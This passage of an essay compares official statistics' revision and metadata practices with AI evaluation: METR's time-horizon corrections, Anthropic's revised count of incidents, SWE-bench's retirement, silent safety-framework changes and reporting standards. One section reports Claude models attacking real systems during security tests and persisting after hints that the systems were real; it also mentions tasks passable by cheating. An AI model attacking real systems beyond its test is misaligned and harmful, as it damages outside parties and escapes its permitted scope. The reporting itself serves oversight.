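
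Recent models are strong enough to be near the upper end of the suite, which has no task longer than 30 hours. METR fixed the mistake on 3 March 2026 by raising $C$ from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter. Recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%. Earlier models' 50% horizons moved less, although their 80% horizons moved more.

METR's analysis gives another example of how much the slope matters. METR took the results for Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest 50% horizon, and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. This improved the model's results but lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. Without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve became steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

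The 20% error is modest compared with the other uncertainties. METR's confidence intervals often span a factor of two in each direction, and fitting other reasonable curves could lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35%. But the penalty raised the estimated horizons of the strongest models and lowered those of the weakest, so progress looked faster than it was. That bias matters even when confidence intervals are wide, because many people use the time horizon mainly for its trend.

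METR handled the correction much as a good agency would. It called the mistake a mistake, gave the formula, put the size of the effect in its opening paragraph and drew a chart of old and new values for every model. It also went looking for further problems, on the sensible ground that finding one error makes others more likely. A table of old and new values, like the bureau's, would be easier to reuse than a chart, and anyone comparing horizons published before and after March still has to check which version they have. (METR has also changed the set of tasks, which causes a different problem.)

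### Three incidents, then four

The count of incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests changed because the first count was incomplete, which is a more familiar reason for a revision.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents after reviewing 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. To work quickly, the company had an AI agent search the transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR's independent investigation, staff found a set with internet access that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic (2026) reported that this search found the same four incidents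 and no others as severe. *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* (Stan, 2026) dates that assessment to 9 September.

The July and September incident rates aren't directly comparable. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The risk didn't fall by a factor of 2,500, because most of the added transcripts came from work where an incident like this could hardly have happened. A useful rate would divide by the number of runs with possible internet access, but Anthropic's summary doesn't give the number of such runs in the missed set.

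Even the count of four depends on definitions. It covers tests from a single outside partner and leaves out the UK AI Security Institute's report on Mythos 5, which Anthropic plans to assess separately. Four runs that attacked the same company count as one incident, so the four incidents include seven runs. The wide scan ruled out other cases "of similar or worse severity", but there may be milder ones.

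The scan found all four known incidents again, which is somewhat reassuring. But a scan with an 80% chance of catching each incident, independently, would still find all four about 41% of the time ($0.8^4$).

Anthropic also revised its account of the cause. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. By the end of August it also blamed the models' alignment, and in September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements. It explained that it had changed its mind after researchers restarted Mythos 5 partway through its run with stronger hints that the systems were real, and the model mostly kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

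The September assessment is a decent correction because it gives the old count, the new count and the reason for the difference. The first release was weaker. Anthropic wrote in July that the post reflected its current understanding and that it would update any details that changed, but it gave no date for a second count and no estimate of how complete the first one was. The missing transcripts surfaced because an outsider had asked for material. Payroll statistics suggest a better routine for urgent incident counts, one that would make early errors easier to forgive. The publisher would release a figure quickly, label it preliminary, say what share of the records it had searched, and give a date for the full count.

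### One review for each version

The third correction concerns a survey of 16 Anthropic staff about Opus 4.6. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic relied partly on this survey to argue that the risk from AI automating research was very low. One question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

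Five of the 16 had at first given some other answer. Anthropic followed up with them, and four then put the chance below 50%. The fifth never directly answered the question. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) classed it as a significant issue that Anthropic's report had counted this missing answer as a no. The accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one blank.

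Anthropic was expected to fix the wording, so METR reviewed both the old text and the new. Reviewing only the old text would soon have meant criticising a sentence that no longer existed, while reviewing only the new text would have hidden that the sentence was ever there. The updated review drops the issue with the survey count and a minor one about the missing word "modest", and an appendix lists the two deletions and the reasons for them. METR recommends that readers use the original review, since it covers the report as METR received it. METR (2026) had done the same in March for two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

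The two versions of METR's review are vintages of a judgement rather than a number, and comparing them shows how much the correction would change. METR changed its verdict on whether Anthropic had presented its evidence adequately from a significant issue to no issues, but it did not change its verdict on the evidence itself. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report failed to establish this, partly because the lowest answer available was "<50%", which could mean anything from 0% to 50%. The updated review mentions the miscount only in a footnote and the appendix, where a hurried reader could miss it, but it makes clear that correcting the miscount would not be enough.

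A weakness of this approach, which statistical agencies avoid, is that METR wrote its updated review before Anthropic had published its changes. The review therefore assesses what METR expected the corrected report to say. METR promises another update if the published changes materially affect its opinion. It would have been simpler for Anthropic to publish the corrected report first.

Anthropic already keeps a good record of changes elsewhere. The system card for Opus 4.6 opens with a dated changelog. One entry changes a benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. Another adds the word "frontier" to the description of an earlier commitment about future models, a narrowing that a reader comparing two undated copies could easily miss.

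Agencies try to do four things when they change a figure, and the three corrections compare with the payroll benchmark as follows:

| | Old figure kept? | Cause stated? | Size of change given? | Next update announced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll benchmark | Yes, beside the new one | Yes | Yes, for each month | Yes, with its month |
| METR's time horizons | Yes, in a chart | Yes, with the formula | Yes, up to 20% | No date |
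| Anthropic's incident count | Yes | Yes | Partly: one more incident, but not how many more runs | METR's investigation, initially eight weeks |
| Staff survey, as corrected by METR | Yes, in the original review | Yes | Yes, one answer in 16 | Only if Anthropic's edits differ materially |

### Do revisions damage trust?

In August 2025, the commissioner of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lost her job after a round of routine revisions. A developer's press office could conclude from this that the safest policy is never to revise anything. A year earlier, a preliminary benchmark revision of −818,000 jobs had drawn attention from Congress, but the final revision was −598,000, so the preliminary figure had overstated the problem.

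Without revisions, the official record would still show that the United States gained 147,000 jobs in June 2025, when the best current estimate is a loss of 20,000. If the Bureau of Labor Statistics waited for the third estimate before publishing anything, everyone who needs an early figure would have to rely on private guesses for two months, with no record of how often those guesses were wrong.

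The long record also shows that big revisions don't mean an agency is failing. The bureau found that monthly revisions had tended to shrink as it replaced postal questionnaires with faster methods, and USAFacts' *Ask an Analyst* shows the same decline from 1979 to the mid-2010s, apart from spikes in recessions. The Cleveland Fed found no break in the pattern of benchmark revisions between 1980 and 2025, or when it extended the test back to 1965. It judged the March 2025 revision of −0.54% to be only just outside the normal range of ±0.5%. Critics and defenders of the bureau can settle this sort of argument with data because earlier versions of the figures still exist.

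The critics do have a point. The Cleveland Fed also found that past benchmark revisions help to predict later ones. Revisions would be unpredictable if first estimates used all the available information. Ten downward revisions in a row look like the same problem, although one persistent cause could easily explain all ten. When it released the 2025 benchmark, the bureau also changed its model of firms opening and closing to use current survey data every month.

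None of these studies measures public trust, and the dismissal suggests that a good statistical record offers limited protection against an angry president. The record does support the narrower claim that a series can be routinely revised and still be accurate, and that keeping the old figures makes it possible to prove this.

The schedule is harder for AI developers to copy, because several new models can appear in the 11 months before a payroll benchmark arrives. But old scores are still the baseline for each new model, so an error in them carries forward. There are too few corrections so far for a mean revision to be very informative about any one indicator, but their direction is still worth recording. Anthropic's September correction raised the company's incident count and replaced a flattering explanation with a harsher one. A public log of changes would let outsiders notice if a developer's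 corrections nearly always made its models look safer, which would give them reason to suspect that the developer checked bad results more carefully than good ones.

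## How can figures stay comparable when the test or the rule changes?

A producer may change its method even when the old figures were correct, perhaps because the questionnaire is dated or the test has become too easy. The figures from before and after the change can then be correct but not comparable. Statisticians call the point where this happens a *series break*.

### How agencies change a method

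A statistical agency normally announces a change in method in advance, as the British code asks, because other people's contracts, forecasts and benefit rules may depend on the figure. It then runs the old and new methods side by side for a while. For example, before the United States switched to a redesigned household survey of employment in January 1994, its statisticians tried the new questionnaire on a separate sample for about a year and a half. Both versions cover the same months, so a steady difference between them must come from the method, not the economy. The drawback is that the agency has to pay for two surveys during the overlap.

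From this overlap, the agency can calculate a *link factor*:

$$k=\frac{x_{\text{old method}}}{x_{\text{new method}}}$$

Multiplying a new figure by $k$ puts it on the old scale, and dividing an old figure by $k$ puts it on the new one. If the agency still has detailed records, it can do better by publishing a recalculated back series, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics did when it removed the double-counted railway jobs from every month back to 1990. If neither remedy is possible, the agency flags the break in its tables and charts so that readers don't mistake the jump for a real change.

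### Two models, two link factors

Suppose an evaluator replaces a test and runs two models on both versions (all the numbers are invented):

| | Old test | New test | Link factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 25 | 1.6 |
| Model B | 20 | 10 | 2.0 |

A later model, C, takes only the new test and scores 30. On the old scale that is 48 using A's factor, or 60 using B's.

A single factor would be right only if the new test were the old one in different units, like kilograms and pounds. Here B loses half its score on the new test and A loses only three eighths, so the new test seems to be harder for the weaker model. If that pattern continues, the right factor for C, which is stronger than both, might be below 1.6. A straight line through the two models' results ($\text{old}=6.7+1.33\times\text{new}$) puts C at about 47, lower than either factor gives. Averaging the two factors would give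 54 and hide the disagreement between them. Large factors can also produce impossible scores near the top of the scale, since a factor of 2.0 turns any new score above 50 into more than 100%.

The gap could also be noise. If the new test has 100 questions, B's score of 10 has a standard error of 3 points. A score of 13 would give a factor of 1.5, and a score of 7 would give 2.9. Running more models on both tests would help show whether the factor varies with ability. This is easier for evaluators, who can run a dozen models in a week, than for a statistical agency, which has only one economy to measure each month.

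Unequal factors also change the apparent speed of progress. Both tests rank A above B, but A's score is twice B's on the old test and 2.5 times B's on the new one. If A came out a year after B, the doubling time is 12 months on the old test and about nine on the new one, although neither model has changed. If the factors were equal, both tests would give the same growth rate.

### METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1

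Much the same thing happened to METR's time horizons in January 2026, when METR changed its tasks and its software together, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and edited 53, so the suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, of which only 102 were unchanged from the old suite. Most of the removals and edits dealt with confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or tasks that a model could easily pass by cheating. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the rest. It also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running tests, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute.

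METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had a horizon under the old version. Some of the others were no longer available, some would have needed heavy adaptation, and some had been too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend. For seven models METR printed both values, in minutes. The last column divides the old by the new, as in the invented example:

| | Old version | New version | Link factor |
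|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4 (later version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | 2.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | 0.85 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 0.90 |

A new model with a horizon of 100 minutes under the new version would have a horizon of 64 to 236 minutes under the old one, depending on which conversion factor one used. METR was right not to offer a factor.

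Most of the new values lie inside the old confidence intervals, but they changed in a pattern. The two oldest models' values fell and the five newer ones' rose, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, equivalent to 6.9-fold growth a year instead of 4.6-fold. (The sets of models behind the two trends overlap but aren't identical.) METR pointed out that 131 days is within the old trend's confidence interval, but also that this interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share many. It concluded that the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and that the quantity being estimated had therefore changed slightly, which amounts to a series break.

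Over the whole period from 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days, but this is less reassuring than it looks because METR hadn't re-estimated GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. It joined their old values to the new values for later models, which assumes a link factor of 1. The nearest models with both values, the two GPT-4s, had factors of 1.54 and 2.36. A factor near 1 may still be right for the earliest models, because their horizons depend mostly on very short tasks and all the added tasks came from a different collection. But METR can't check this without new estimates for those models.

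METR handled the change of software better, because it ran the old and new systems on the same tasks. For o3, it published all four combinations:

| o3's horizon, in minutes | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 94 | 78 |
| New tasks | 116 | 119 |

Changing the tasks lengthened o3's horizon by 23% with the old software and by 53% with the new. Changing the software shortened it by 17% on the old tasks and lengthened it by 3% on the new ones. As with rate and mix effects, the size of each effect depends on which change comes first. METR found that two of five models, o3 and GPT-4o, did significantly better with Vivaria on the old tasks, and it attributed most of the overall change in horizons to the tasks and to chance variation between runs. Few evaluators publish a grid like this, though any that changes two things at once needs one.

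### What survives a change of test

All seven models in METR's comparison ranked in the same order under the old and new versions, but the ratios between their horizons changed. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times that of the later GPT-4 under the old version and 59 times under the new one.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to nearly every claim about the speed of AI progress. A one-degree rise on a thermometer always means the same amount of extra heat. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps like these, so a small rise in a benchmark score might be a trivial gain or a giant one. If so, scores can show which model is better but not by how much, and a link factor converts one distorted scale into another.

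Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, quantifies the objection. Using METR's 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian let a task's difficulty for an AI vary more freely with the time a human needs. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, but elsewhere it rises fairly steadily with each doubling of human time. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This may also help explain why the GPT-4 values moved so much, since they lie in the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small change in success could mean a large change in horizon.

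Some changes of method barely affect the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the human completion times used to calculate the horizons. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, but no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. An adjustment that lengthens every model's horizon by roughly the same proportion acts like a common link factor and cancels out of the growth rate. METR's new tasks moved the horizons of old and new models in opposite directions, so they changed the growth rate.

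METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, now presents versions 1.0 and 1.1 as separate labelled series, with the data for both and a dated log of updates. Readers who see a figure elsewhere still have to work out which version it comes from. For example, the LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* gives recent growth as about tenfold a year, a doubling time of 110 days. That is close to the old version's doubling time since 2024, which is 109 days. The new version's 89 days would mean growth of about 17-fold a year.

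The new version soon needed updating too. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could do almost all of it. In May METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Saturation also makes the results more sensitive to choices in the analysis, as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains. On 20 November METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That article attributes a doubling time of four months to the original plot, but METR's original release in March 2025 gave about seven. Four months is closer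 to the post-2023 trend in version 1.1.

### A series that ended

Sometimes it is best to stop a series. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. For each problem, a model has to fix a fault and pass tests it can't see. OpenAI introduced the benchmark in August 2024. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) links it to the company's safety framework, in which the ability to do software engineering unaided was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy.

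In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. The first came from an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model often failed, each reviewed by at least six engineers. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had serious flaws, such as tests that required a function name the instructions never mentioned. If no legitimate solution could pass those 82, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left almost no room to measure further progress.

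The second reason was contamination, meaning that the models' training data included the answers. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included information from the software's later release notes.

OpenAI, or anyone else with the results for each problem, could have dealt with the 82 flawed problems by publishing a back series, with every old score recalculated on the remaining 418. Contamination is much harder to repair, because each model's score depends partly on how many answers it had seen. No common factor can link the old scores to new ones, and even the order of the models, which survived METR's change, becomes doubtful. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* noted that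 OpenAI might also have had a strategic interest in ending the test, since contamination can inflate the scores of a company's rivals. That is possible, but OpenAI's examples of contamination included its own model.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified but gave no way to convert scores between the two tests. Pro has 731 public tasks in several programming languages, while Verified had only Python. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, moved its public dashboard to Pro, as its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes. The best score on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

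If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task would get 70% from those tasks, so at least 10 of the best model's 80 points came from broken ones. This is possible because some of the broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Faults in the test therefore pushed scores up as well as down, and a reader can't tell from the total which effect was larger. Auditing Pro and running a set of models on both tests before the switch would have taken OpenAI some months, but it would have avoided a retraction.

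### When the rule changes

Safety frameworks can have series breaks too. If a developer reports two years in a row that no model has crossed its threshold for dangerous ability, the statements are comparable only if the threshold stayed the same. If it changed, the developer can flag the break by publishing an account of what changed, such as a changelog, an announcement or a *redline* (a copy of the document with every edit marked).

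Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how complete these accounts are. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the frameworks of twelve developers, chose twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven of them, and traced 710 commitments across the pairs. A change counts as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a result. Zhu then asked whether somebody who read only the developer's account would learn of the change. Three real cases show how the answers differ:

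- *Announced:* Meta used to promise not to release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold, and now allows release with mitigations. Its changelog states this plainly.
- *Partially announced:* Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as its example. The new version refers only to "historical rates". The company told readers that it had "sharpened" its definitions, which identifies the kind of commitment but not the direction.
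- *Silent:* OpenAI had undertaken to keep enabling outside research and government access when it released models. Only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation remains, and none of the twelve items in the changelog mentions the change.

Four of the twelve pairs belong to xAI, which published no account, so the rates cover the other eight. These contain 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 partially announced. Counting partial announcements as silent gives a strict rate of $(118+134)/392$, or 64%. Excluding them gives a lenient rate of $118/392$, or 30%. The rates also depend on the unit of counting, and fell to 49% and 20% when Zhu counted sections of a document instead of single commitments.

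Across all twelve pairs, 75% of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it, or moved it out of the framework. Developers also added 173 new commitments. If those are included, the share falls to just under half of all material changes. These counts don't show whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because they don't measure whether the new commitments make up for the lost ones.

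Developers were also less open about weakenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, against 52% of strengthenings, and the difference ran the same way in seven of the eight pairs. But on the lenient reading the rates are about the same, at 33% and 30%. Developers mentioned the general area of the change about as often for weakenings as for strengthenings, but they were vaguer about what they had weakened and how. Zhu does not infer intent, since changelog writers may simply be more interested in the parts they added.

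The study's main weakness is that no second human coded the data. Zhu wrote the rules, made the first decisions with help from a Claude model, and settled the disputed cases. All the checks on this work came from other runs of Claude models, some of which judged documents by Anthropic, their own developer. For two of these second coders, agreement with Zhu on what counts as announced fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Their strict rates were still close to Zhu's on the same sample, at 52% and 55% against 58%. The lenient rate is less stable, falling from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Zhu published both sets of results, so readers can see the change. The study also doesn't compare AI with other industries, where revised standards may be just as poorly explained.

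Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. California and the EU already require some explanation when a framework changes, but a developer can explain at length why it revised a document without listing what it revised. Anthropic's account of its move from version 2.2 to 3.0 of its framework was about 14,000 words long, yet 58 of the 86 material changes still counted as silent under the strict reading. Anthropic published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, which was the largest.

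Software can produce a redline in seconds, and the redline marks every textual change. When Zhu traced a small revision in full, the redline showed all five material changes, while the changelog and version history together omitted two on the strict reading. But a redline gives a comma the same prominence as a lost commitment, and readers couldn't tell from this one which way two of the five changes went. A developer could also satisfy a duty to list material changes with a list that plays down what matters, since the developer would decide which changes are material. Publishing the list and the redline together would make that easier to catch. Developers would also have to stop replacing files under the same version label. Meta replaced a file this way in March 2025, when it narrowed its framework's scope from models that match or exceed the frontier to only those that exceed it.

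A parallel run would show readers whether a new threshold changed any result, which even a complete list can't do. For the first model it assesses under a revised framework, a developer could report whether the model crosses each of the old and new thresholds. Google DeepMind, for instance, could have stated once more whether its models had doubled the 2020–2024 pace of AI progress, so that readers would know whether the looser wording had made any difference yet.

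## What has to be published beside the figure?

Readers can recognise a changed test or threshold only if the publisher described both the old and new versions. Statisticians call the description that accompanies a figure *metadata*. It covers what the figure measures, how the producer collected and processed the data, and how large the error might be.

### The file behind Danish inflation

Statistics Denmark (2025) keeps a metadata file for its harmonised index of consumer prices, a version of the consumer price index that EU countries calculate by common rules. Some of its entries:

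- *Coverage:* household spending on Danish territory, including by foreign visitors and by people in prisons and old people's homes, but not spending by Danes abroad. The index leaves out illegal drugs and prostitution.
- *Collection:* about 24,000 prices from some 1,500 shops, companies and institutions, most of them monthly. The sources include price collectors who visit shops, supermarket scanner data and digital questionnaires.
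- *Non-response:* less than 1%.
- *Timeliness:* publication at 8 a.m. on the 10th of the following month, or the next working day.
- *Comparability:* a series from January 1997. Under EU rules, a country may use a different method if it shifts the index by no more than about 0.1 percentage points a year.
- *Revisions:* none in the last ten years.
- *Contact:* a unit and a postal address. The agency withholds the contact person's name, phone number and email address, citing data protection law.

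The file gives no number for sampling error and explains why. Nobody has a complete list of the products on sale in Denmark, so the agency can't draw a random sample of them, and the usual formulas don't apply. Instead, the agency describes the likely biases in words. Shoppers switch to cheaper goods and cheaper shops, products improve, new products enter the index late, and the sample misses purchases from foreign online shops that aren't registered in Denmark. This description is candid, but a reader still can't tell whether the biases add up to 0.1 percentage points or 1.

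Some entries are weaker. Under user satisfaction, the agency writes that it doesn't survey users but that the quality is generally seen as satisfactory. A form can't prevent an answer like that, but it puts the answer where a critic will find it. Such an answer is harder to find when the publisher can choose what to discuss.

### Shared headings

Statistics Denmark takes these headings from the Single Integrated Metadata Structure (SIMS), which has 19 main concepts, from contact details to data revision. European agencies used to have one form for producers of statistics and another for users. Eurostat's *ESS Handbook for Quality and Metadata Reports* (2020) explains that SIMS combined the two in 2013 to simplify reporting. An agency can now draw a short report for users and a more technical one for producers from the same set of answers. A 2023 European Commission recommendation invites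 member states to use these concepts, according to Morente-Oria's *SIMS* (2025).

Most of them derive from SDMX (Statistical Data and Metadata eXchange), an international standard for passing statistics between computers. SDMX attaches codes to each number to identify what it describes. For Danish inflation, these would include the frequency (monthly), the unit (an index with 2015 as 100), the product group (all items) and the country. A program can then collect the same series for every EU country, along with each agency's description of it, without anyone retyping a table.

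The International Monetary Fund (IMF) runs three tiers of standards for publishing data, which countries join by making commitments. The IMF's *Mauritius Adheres to the International Monetary Fund's Special Data Dissemination Standard Plus* (2026) traces them to the financial crises of the mid and late 1990s, which exposed gaps in the available data. Countries in the middle tier, the Special Data Dissemination Standard, undertake to publish metadata as well as data. According to *Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS)* (1996), a summary from the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, they must disclose, among other things, the laws governing the statistics, which officials see the data early, the revision policy, and major changes of method before they happen.

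Mauritius became the 32nd country to join the top tier in March 2026, according to Channel Africa's *Mauritius becomes first African country to adopt IMF’s highest data transparency standard*. The IMF's chief statistician said that this could strengthen the country's credibility in international capital markets, which is a practical reason to fill in a form. AI developers have less obvious rewards for filling in the forms that several groups have written for them.

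### STREAM: a checklist for dangerous abilities

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a developer should report about benchmark tests of a model's chemical and biological abilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what to report |
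|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger the test relates to; which scores would rule it in or out; a sample question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions; who wrote the answer key; how far graders agreed |
| Elicitation (drawing out the model's full ability) | 3 | Exact model version; active safeguards; prompts and tools |
| Performance | 3 | Average or best score; statistical error and number of runs; results under other conditions |
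| Baseline | 5 | How human experts did, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | 5 | What would have changed the conclusion; how long staff had to consider the results before release; disagreements |

A grader gives each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1 point. Meeting the minimum requirement earns 0.5, and meeting the further requirements as well earns 1. On the criterion for statistical error, for example, a report that gives only a score of 47% gets 0. Adding a confidence interval earns 0.5, and also stating the number of runs earns 1. The grader repeats this for every test in the report, except that the developer can answer the interpretation questions once for all tests.

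Not every criterion applies to every test, because some are alternatives. By my count of the groups, a multiple-choice test with a human baseline

 faces 20 of the 28. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it earns full marks throughout, and they added the half points to recognise honest but incomplete efforts.

The information also has to be in the report itself. If a benchmark's creators published human scores in their own paper, the developer gets no credit for them unless its report repeats them. This is strict, but it saves readers from gathering the evidence from several documents. Developers may leave out hazardous details without losing points if they show them to an independent party, such as a government institute, that vouches for them in the report.

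STREAM grades only the reporting. A developer could score full marks for perfectly describing a useless test, so a high grade doesn't show whether the model is safe. The Danish file has the same limitation, since it would be just as complete for a badly designed index.

### Every Eval Ever: a record that programs can read

STREAM is for people who write and read reports. The common format from Batzner and colleagues does for evaluation results roughly what SDMX does for official statistics. Each record describes one test run and has five blocks: who produced the result, which model they tested and how they accessed it, the settings, the scores, and (optionally) the individual test items. Few fields are compulsory, so the database can include old results with missing information.

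The score block includes the unit because the same result can produce different numbers in different units. Perplexity, for example, measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. Batzner and colleagues calculated it for the model Llama-2-7B in two common ways. Dividing the total prediction error by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) gave 5.47, while dividing it by the number of words gave 8.79. Someone who compared the two figures under the label "perplexity" would mistake the change of unit for a large difference in performance.

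The item block is a separate file with one line for each test item. It can hold the question, the reference answer, the model's output (or an agent's full transcript), the score, the time taken and any error message. A code computed from the question and its reference answer lets a program match the same item across models, even if publishers number their questions differently.

Batzner and colleagues showed the value of these files by rerunning 14 benchmarks on three models and comparing the results with the official ones item by item. On one reasoning test, the official record for the Pythia model contained only empty answers, each scored zero. In the rerun, the model answered, and its scores were low but not zero. A total of zero would have looked like a lack of ability, when the cause was a fault in how the model was run. In a test of dangerous abilities, that mistake would be falsely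 reassuring.

The format also has a procedure for corrections, though nobody had needed it when Batzner and colleagues described it. Contributors can't edit an accepted record, so they add a new one and the two link to each other, much as an agency keeps an old vintage beside its replacement. A retracted record stays in the database with a flag and a reason.

### Evaluation Cards: what is missing

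*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) combined this database with descriptions of benchmarks and models, and counted the gaps in about 102,000 published results. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test. The limit on output length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, from 93.9%. For tests of agents, every combination lacked the plan for the evaluation and the limits on it.

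Developers documented their own tests less well than outsiders did. Developers and outsiders had both published results for 180 pairings of a model with a benchmark. The outsiders' records included an average of 16.6% of the basic settings, while the developers' records included none.

The benchmarks were also poorly documented. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that Ghosh and colleagues looked for, or three fields out of 28. The documentation nearly always included scores but often left out intended uses and known limitations.

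These figures probably overstate how much publishers leave out. Much of the database comes from papers and leaderboards, so a blank can mean that the collecting software missed a setting described elsewhere. One of the fields that was empty for every benchmark, which records whether anyone still maintains it, depends on developers volunteering the answer to Evaluation Cards. But a setting that software can't find is also hard for a reader to find, and it is hard to attribute the whole difference between developers and outsiders to gaps in collection.

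Independent confirmation was rare. For 98.2% of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. Some of those differences may be due to chance, since the 5% threshold is the same for a test of 50 questions as for one of 5,000.

Ghosh and colleagues fill in their cards automatically wherever they can, because evaluators have seldom adopted forms they must complete by hand. McCaslin and colleagues are more hopeful about such forms and found that a few sentences were enough for many of their criteria. Both may be right about different parts of a form, since software can copy a temperature setting from a log, but only the staff involved know whether they disagreed about the result.

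### Audit Cards: who did the testing

A complete record of settings doesn't show whether the tester had a reason to want a low score. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a template for reporting this kind of context. It covers who the testers were, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work, with space for justifications, assumptions and limitations throughout.

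Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025 on each point, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one. The average was 1.25 for what the testers examined, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the testers were chosen and paid, where 17 of the 20 reports scored zero. Many were developers' accounts of their own tests, so readers could guess who had paid. Even so, a report could get full marks by disclosing and explaining a weakness, such as the lack of outside review.

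The table compares the main fields with those in the Danish file. Evaluation Cards takes its test results from Every Eval Ever, so the two share a column.

| | Danish price index | STREAM | Every Eval Ever and Evaluation Cards | Audit Cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whose spending, where and on what | Threat; number of questions; choice of any subset | Benchmark and its source | Scope and purpose |
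| Definitions | Index, product groups, base year | Answer format and scoring | Metric, scale, whether lower is better | Key terms |
| Method | Shops, scanner data, questionnaires | Model version, safeguards, prompts, graders | Software, settings, route of access | Procedure, access, resources |
| Missing answers | Non-response rate | Refusals, if they affected the result | Error message for each item | None |
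| Error | Biases in words, no number | Interval and number of runs | Standard error, interval, sample size (optional) | Limitations in words |
| Timing | Fixed release time each month | Time to consider results before release | Dates of the run and the record | When the result goes out of date |
| Corrections | Revision policy and history | None | Links between old and new records; retractions | Route for corrections |
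| Contact | Unit and address | None | Organisation behind the result | Contact details |
| Independence | Legal mandate | Developer's role in creating the test | Developer or outside party | Testers' background, selection and pay |

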